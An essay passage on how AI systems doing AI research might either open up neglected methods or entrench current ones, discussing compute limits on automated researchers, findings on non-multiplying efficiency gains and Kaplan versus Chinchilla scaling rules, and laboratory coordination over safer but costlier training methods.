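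### When AI does the research

As AI systems do more AI research, they could make neglected methods much easier to test. An AI system could rewrite the software for an unusual architecture and spend the equivalent of years tuning it, without the career risk a human researcher would face. A lack of tools and skills would then be less of an obstacle.

The same systems could also entrench current methods. They learned the field from its papers and code, where transformers and the usual benchmarks are everywhere, and their developers will probably ask them to improve the scores people already track. I don't know of good evidence on which effect is stronger.

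Computing power will limit automated researchers in either case. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the individual improvements they tested saved less than half the computing. One set of changes would have reduced the computing needed by a factor of 21.7 if the savings had multiplied, but the actual reduction was a factor of 7.9. Testing one change at a time can therefore be misleading. They also calculate that Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues studied and diverge only in larger models, so a thousand automated researchers running small experiments could also have missed the difference.

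Cheaper research would help least with coordination among laboratories. If an AI system discovers a training method that is both safer and cheaper, laboratories will adopt it as quickly as they adopted Chinchilla's rule. But if the method is safer and slightly worse at everything customers pay for, laboratories will still have to agree on what to do about it, even if an excellent experiment shows the tradeoff sooner.
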